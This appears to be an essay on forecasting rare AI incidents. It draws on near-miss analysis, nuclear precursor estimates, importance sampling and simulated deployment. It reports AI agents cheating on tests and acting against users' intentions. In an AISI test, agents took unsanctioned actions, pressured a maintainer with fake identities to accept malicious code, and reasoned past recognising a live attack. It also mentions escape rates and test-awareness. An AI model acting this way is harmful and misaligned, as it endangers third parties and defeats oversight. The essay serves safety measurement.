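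METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides a lower bound, listing 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. Another 21 come from reports that Anthropic published with its models, and three come from OpenAI. The gap between the two companies reflects how many detailed cases each published, and isn't evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

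A list that misses most cases can still show a trend if it misses the same share each year. If it includes a tenth of all cases in both years and its entries double, the number of cases has doubled too. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods instead of estimating absolute numbers. This reasoning doesn't work for the agent cases, because the July disclosures changed how hard companies looked for incidents.

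### Why a good rate is not a forecast for the year

The record for self-driving cars is good enough to estimate a crash rate per mile. Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports to the US road safety agency and estimates of miles driven to calculate a rate of 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024, based on 537 crashes in 57 million miles. The reports may include duplicates, but chance alone would give that rate a margin of error of only about 9%.

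Someone using that rate at the end of 2024 to forecast the next year's crashes would have predicted 537 if she assumed the same mileage, or roughly 1,760 if she knew the cars would drive about 187 million miles. The actual number was 1,021, because the cars drove 3.3 times as far and the rate fell to 5.4 per million miles. Both forecasts would have been badly wrong, although the starting rate was fairly accurate.

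In general, if people use a system at a rate $u(t)$ and it causes $r(t)$ incidents per unit of use, the expected number in the next year is

$$\int_0^1 u(t)\,r(t)\,dt.$$

Past data provide at best an estimate of $r$ up to now. If $r$ stays the same but the use of agents doubles every four months, the next year would bring 3.4 times as many incidents as it would with constant use. If use doubled every eight months, the factor would be 1.8. If the rate per run also halved as often as use doubled, there would be no increase. Data on more past incidents would make the estimate of $r$ more precise, but we still wouldn't know which of these futures to expect.

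Few researchers have tried to make such forecasts for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as being at an early stage and mostly concerned with causes and general patterns, whereas forecasting incidents is well established in other safety-critical fields. *Dark Speculation* (2025) does propose a frequency-based model of AI catastrophes, in which catastrophes arrive as a Poisson process and each has a random severity. The estimated frequency is the number of catastrophes, $N$, divided by the length of the period, and the estimated severity is their average severity. The model omits slow changes in risk by design, so it doesn't account for growing use of AI.

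With no recorded catastrophes, the estimated frequency is zero, and estimating severity requires dividing by zero. In the paper, the events can therefore be speculative as well as observed. The formula gives 2% a year if analysts imagine two catastrophes in the next 100 years, and 10% if they imagine ten.

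## Can near misses and tests supply the missing cases?

Because there are no recorded AI catastrophes to count, a forecaster can look for evidence in events that happen more often. These include *near misses*, also called precursors, which could have led to a catastrophe but did not. They also include test failures, which developers count by running a model thousands of times. Both can supply plenty of cases, but the forecaster still has to estimate how often a near miss would turn into a catastrophe, or how often a test failure would occur in ordinary use.

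### Why counting near misses is not enough

If near misses happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and each has a chance $q$ of escalating, the rate of catastrophes is $\lambda q$. Suppose a valve at a chemical plant has jammed 30 times in ten years without causing an explosion. Then $\lambda$ is 3 a year. By the rule of three, the upper bound on $q$ is about 10%, so the upper bound on the rate of explosions is about 0.3 a year.

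Someone who had never heard of the jams would get the same answer from the ten years without an explosion, because 3/10 is also 0.3. In general, if there were $n$ near misses in $T$ years and none escalated, the bound is

$$\frac{n}{T}\times\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{T}.$$

The number of near misses cancels out of the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes. More near misses without a catastrophe lower the bound on the chance that each leads to one, but they also raise the rate of near misses. So the 15 published episodes of AI agents acting without permission add little information about how often catastrophes happen. They put an upper bound of 18% on the chance that such an episode leads to mass deaths, but multiplying that by the rate of episodes gives roughly the same bound as nine months without mass deaths gives alone.

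Near misses help only if there is separate evidence about $q$. If engineers have tested the plant's backup valve 1,000 times and it failed twice, they can put $q$ at about 0.2% and expect an explosion about every 170 years. This holds only if the backup fails as rarely in a real emergency as on the test bench, and it may fail more often, because corrosion that jams the first valve may well jam the second.

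The rate of near misses can be hard to measure too. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the insurance analyst Markus Gesmann agreed that this is a problem for insurers, who learn about losses but not about how often a policyholder was lucky. Hurricanes are an exception because meteorologists track them whether or not they hit anything, so insurers can recalculate the risk after each near miss. Devices that record how people drive are starting to give car insurers similar information.

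### How the nuclear regulator estimates escalation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated $q$ for individual events since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When a plant reports a failure, analysts take the model from that plant's probabilistic safety assessment. They mark the broken parts as failed, leave the other parts at their usual failure probabilities, and calculate the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

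As a simplified example, suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid. Its two emergency generators fail together one time in 1,000, and when that happens, the operators restore power too late one time in ten. The chance that the outage damages the core is then one in 10,000. Analysts can make this estimate even if no plant has ever melted down, because engineers regularly test whether emergency generators start, which provides many cases for that step.

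One of the most serious precursors was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The lining held, but the Commission's analysts estimated that the hole and other defects at the plant had together added about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of core damage over a year. No other reactor had run with such a hole, so the analysts had to calculate how likely the lining was to burst instead of counting past cases.

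The method relies on the same kind of model that has implied fewer core melts than reactors have had. It is more reliable than a full safety assessment because the first failures really happened, so there are fewer steps to model. But if the engineers have overlooked a way for the core to melt, the method will give too low a probability to an event that nearly melted the core in that way.

### Heinrich's ratio

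In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If that ratio were the same everywhere, $q$ would be 1/330 for any accident, and a manager could estimate the risk of a major injury by counting minor ones.

Later records don't support a fixed ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found ten minor injuries for each serious one, not 29. The ratio also changes over time. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by almost a quarter between 2010 and 2022, from 3.5 to 2.7 per 100 full-time workers. With a fixed ratio, the rate of fatal injuries would have fallen by the same proportion, but across all industries it went from 3.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 full-time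 workers.

Small accidents and disasters often have different causes. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Preventing slips and cuts does little to stop a tower from overflowing with fuel. Similarly, if a developer halves how often its AI agents cheat on programming tasks, it can't assume that they will break into other companies' systems half as often.

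### Asking how past events could have been worse

Catastrophe modellers have a more general method for using near misses. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, considers what changes would have pushed a past event towards disaster and how likely each change was. This gives a table of possible losses and their probabilities for each event, so a short history yields many more cases.

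Woo's best example is the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. It erupted in 1995 for the first time since 1630, and by 1997 it had destroyed the island's capital. Before the eruption, that long gap suggested a rate of about 0.3% a year. But there had also been unrest under the volcano in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s. If these were failed eruptions, the yearly chance of an eruption is the rate of unrest times the chance that unrest leads to an eruption. Woo puts the result at about 1% a year.

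With about three episodes of unrest per century, a 1% annual chance of eruption implies that roughly one episode in three leads to an eruption. The three episodes can't supply that figure, since none of them led to one. Woo would get it from a model of the causes, such as magma movements and earthquakes. He also chose the example after the volcano had erupted. A fairer test of the method would take all the volcanoes that had shown unrest but had not erupted for centuries, and check how many then erupted.

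The evidence for the probabilities in Woo's other examples varies widely. In 1991 a wildfire in the hills above Oakland, California, destroyed more than 3,800 homes and stopped only when the wind changed. Woo estimates a few percent chance that the wind would have lasted another half-day, and decades of weather records can support such an estimate. In 1994 French commandos stormed a hijacked plane after an informant revealed that the hijackers planned to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. Woo says the chance of the informant failing was at least 10%, but he cites no record of comparable informants, so the figure is a judgement.

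The analyst also has to decide at what point history could have gone differently. In 2004 forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of striking New Orleans as an extreme storm, but it turned away. An analyst who used an earlier or later forecast would have got a different probability for the same near miss.

Adding near misses to a list of actual disasters without a correction can also count the same danger twice, which makes the risk look too high. Suppose 100 storms reach a point where forecasters correctly give each a 25% chance of hitting a city, and 25 of them do. An analyst who counts the 25 hits and then adds a quarter of a hit for each of the 75 misses gets about 44. She can avoid this by counting a quarter of a hit for each of the 100 storms, whether or not it hit the city, which gives the correct total of 25.

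### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Tests can produce cases that are alike by design. A tester can repeat one task, or draw tasks at random from a defined set and give each one to a separate copy of the same model. The next run is exchangeable with the earlier ones if its task is drawn from the same set and nothing else changes.

The main difficulty with testing for extremely rare failures is the number of runs needed. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

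Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, made this argument about aircraft in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose software must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At exactly that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would be 114 years.

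Having several teams write the program separately, so that the plane crashes only if all the versions fail together, does not avoid the testing problem. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 flights, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion flights. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm this independence without the same impossible amount of testing. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the failures may not be independent.

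AI models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once. If each run takes an hour, 10,000 copies can finish 3 million runs in less than two weeks. But people also use AI on a huge scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At one failure per million queries, a billion daily queries would produce 1,000 failures a day.

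That calculation also depends on what the test covered. The same paper reports 9,000 responses from each model, produced by 90 prompts that were each run 100 times. The repeated runs show how often the model fails on each of those prompts, but an estimate of its failure rate on other prompts is based on only 90 cases.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Even if a failure is too rare to appear in a test, its probability may show a pattern. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request still has a small chance of answering it. That chance could be one in a million or one in a thousand, and the difference is informative even when every response in the test was harmless.

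Write $Q(n)$ for the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to argue that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, and then extend the curve to larger $n$.

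Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.75, so the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same.

| Queries, $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability of the worst query in $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
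| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

Many small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a few hundred or a thousand of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of others. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

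Another test used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, under many different sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only 0.05 on average, although a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

Like the curves for wars and epidemics, the method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data. Here researchers can at least check this assumption, because queries are easy to produce. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. They think the method could go further, but they didn't test it at the scale of millions or billions of queries.

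Jones and colleagues also drew their "deployment" queries from the same source as their test queries. In effect, the method assumes all the queries are exchangeable. Real users may ask for things that no tester thought of, and an attacker can change tactics after seeing the model's answers. The researchers leave the effect of such differences to later work.

### Making rare failures more common

Several papers from 2026 try to measure small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling*. It takes responses from a version of a model altered to give harmful answers more often, and weights each response by how likely the original model was to give it.

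Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered one does so once in five. In 500 responses from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. If the original was 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful response. The estimated rate for the original model is then (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would most likely have contained no harmful ones.

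Unlike the similarity weights that a doctor might give her past patients, these weights don't depend on judgment, because researchers can calculate exactly how likely each model was to produce a given response. The method works poorly if the altered model rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on five fairly small models that anyone can download.

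Angell and colleagues found that testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another.

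Another method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive text. They first find the prompts that give the longest responses, say the top tenth. They then search among similar prompts for the top tenth of those, and so on. If it takes four steps to reach the target length, the probability is about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

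This has the same form as the rate of near misses times the chance that one escalates. But unlike someone studying reactors or hurricanes, a tester can go back to each near miss and produce as many new cases from it as she needs, so each factor can be estimated from its own cases.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 responses to get an estimate. But their prompts were artificial strings of words, drawn from a distribution they had constructed using another model. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different distribution, and they warn readers not to treat the estimates as rates in real use.

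Checking any of these methods requires a way to score estimates of tiny probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scores that still work when a method wrongly returns zero. These scores can also penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits decisions about whether to release a model, where an underestimate is usually the worse mistake.

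### Ten runs out of 122

A cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 shows how much the conditions of a test matter. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in a simulated network, spread across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

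| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be 10% to 36%, but they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than this interval. The 8% for all the runs depends mostly on how many of them used Mythos 5.

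AISI had also chosen conditions that made such behaviour more likely. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

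In Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access. The share in AISI's test was about 1,900 times as high, though AISI also counted failed attempts. All of AISI's runs gave the model a way to reach an outside system, while most of Anthropic's probably didn't. Although both sets of tests involved AI agents hacking, neither rate would have been useful for predicting the other.

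Woo's questions apply here too. The attack on the software project would have gone further if the person in charge had accepted the code. To estimate how far it was likely to go, one would need to know how often such people accept malicious code and how many computers would then have run it. AISI says only that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Security researchers could study how people respond to similar attempts by human attackers, which would at least provide evidence about how often they accept malicious code.

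### From a test to ordinary use

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, gives an escape rate of 1.5% in adversarial tests. Such tests try to provoke the failure that they measure. To turn the result into a rate for ordinary use, write $\pi$ for the share of ordinary tasks that resemble the tests. The overall rate is

$$\pi\,r_{\text{test}}+(1-\pi)\,r_{\text{other}},$$

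where $r_{\text{test}}$ is the rate in the tests and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the rate in all other tasks. If one ordinary task in 1,000 resembles the tests, the first term is 15 escapes per million tasks. If one in a million does, it is 15 per billion. The tests don't measure $\pi$, and they provide no direct evidence about $r_{\text{other}}$.

Even when a task resembles the tests, ordinary use may have safeguards that the tests lacked. Safeguards in ChatGPT, for example, could cut one kind of misbehaviour more than a hundredfold. AISI therefore says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour it saw would be in other settings.

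A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. It might behave well because it expects to be watched, which would make the measured rate too low, or it might do something harmful because it thinks the situation is unreal. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, in one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, correctly worked out that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. A test rate that includes such cases could be too high for ordinary work, where a model has less reason to think the situation is unreal.

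Tests can avoid artificial tasks by starting from real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, appeared in the new replies. After the new model's release, they measured the same rates in real conversations, a direct check that few other forecasts of AI misbehaviour have had.

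OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5. It also reports that the method largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse, a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real tools, and say that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

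Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on the average score chosen in advance. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8. So assuming no change worked well for many common failures, but less well when rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

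The replayed conversations were ordinary chats, but most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved agents. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by replaying 120,000 tasks from its own employees, with another AI model imitating the tools so that the agent couldn't affect live systems. A program did little better than chance at telling the simulated runs from the real ones. But OpenAI's employees may use agents differently from outside customers.

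Real conversations also contain few examples of anything very rare. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages in these experiments. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. So OpenAI still uses adversarial tests to look for the rarest and most serious failures. Those tests can find such a failure, but they can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, because testers choose the tasks to provoke it.
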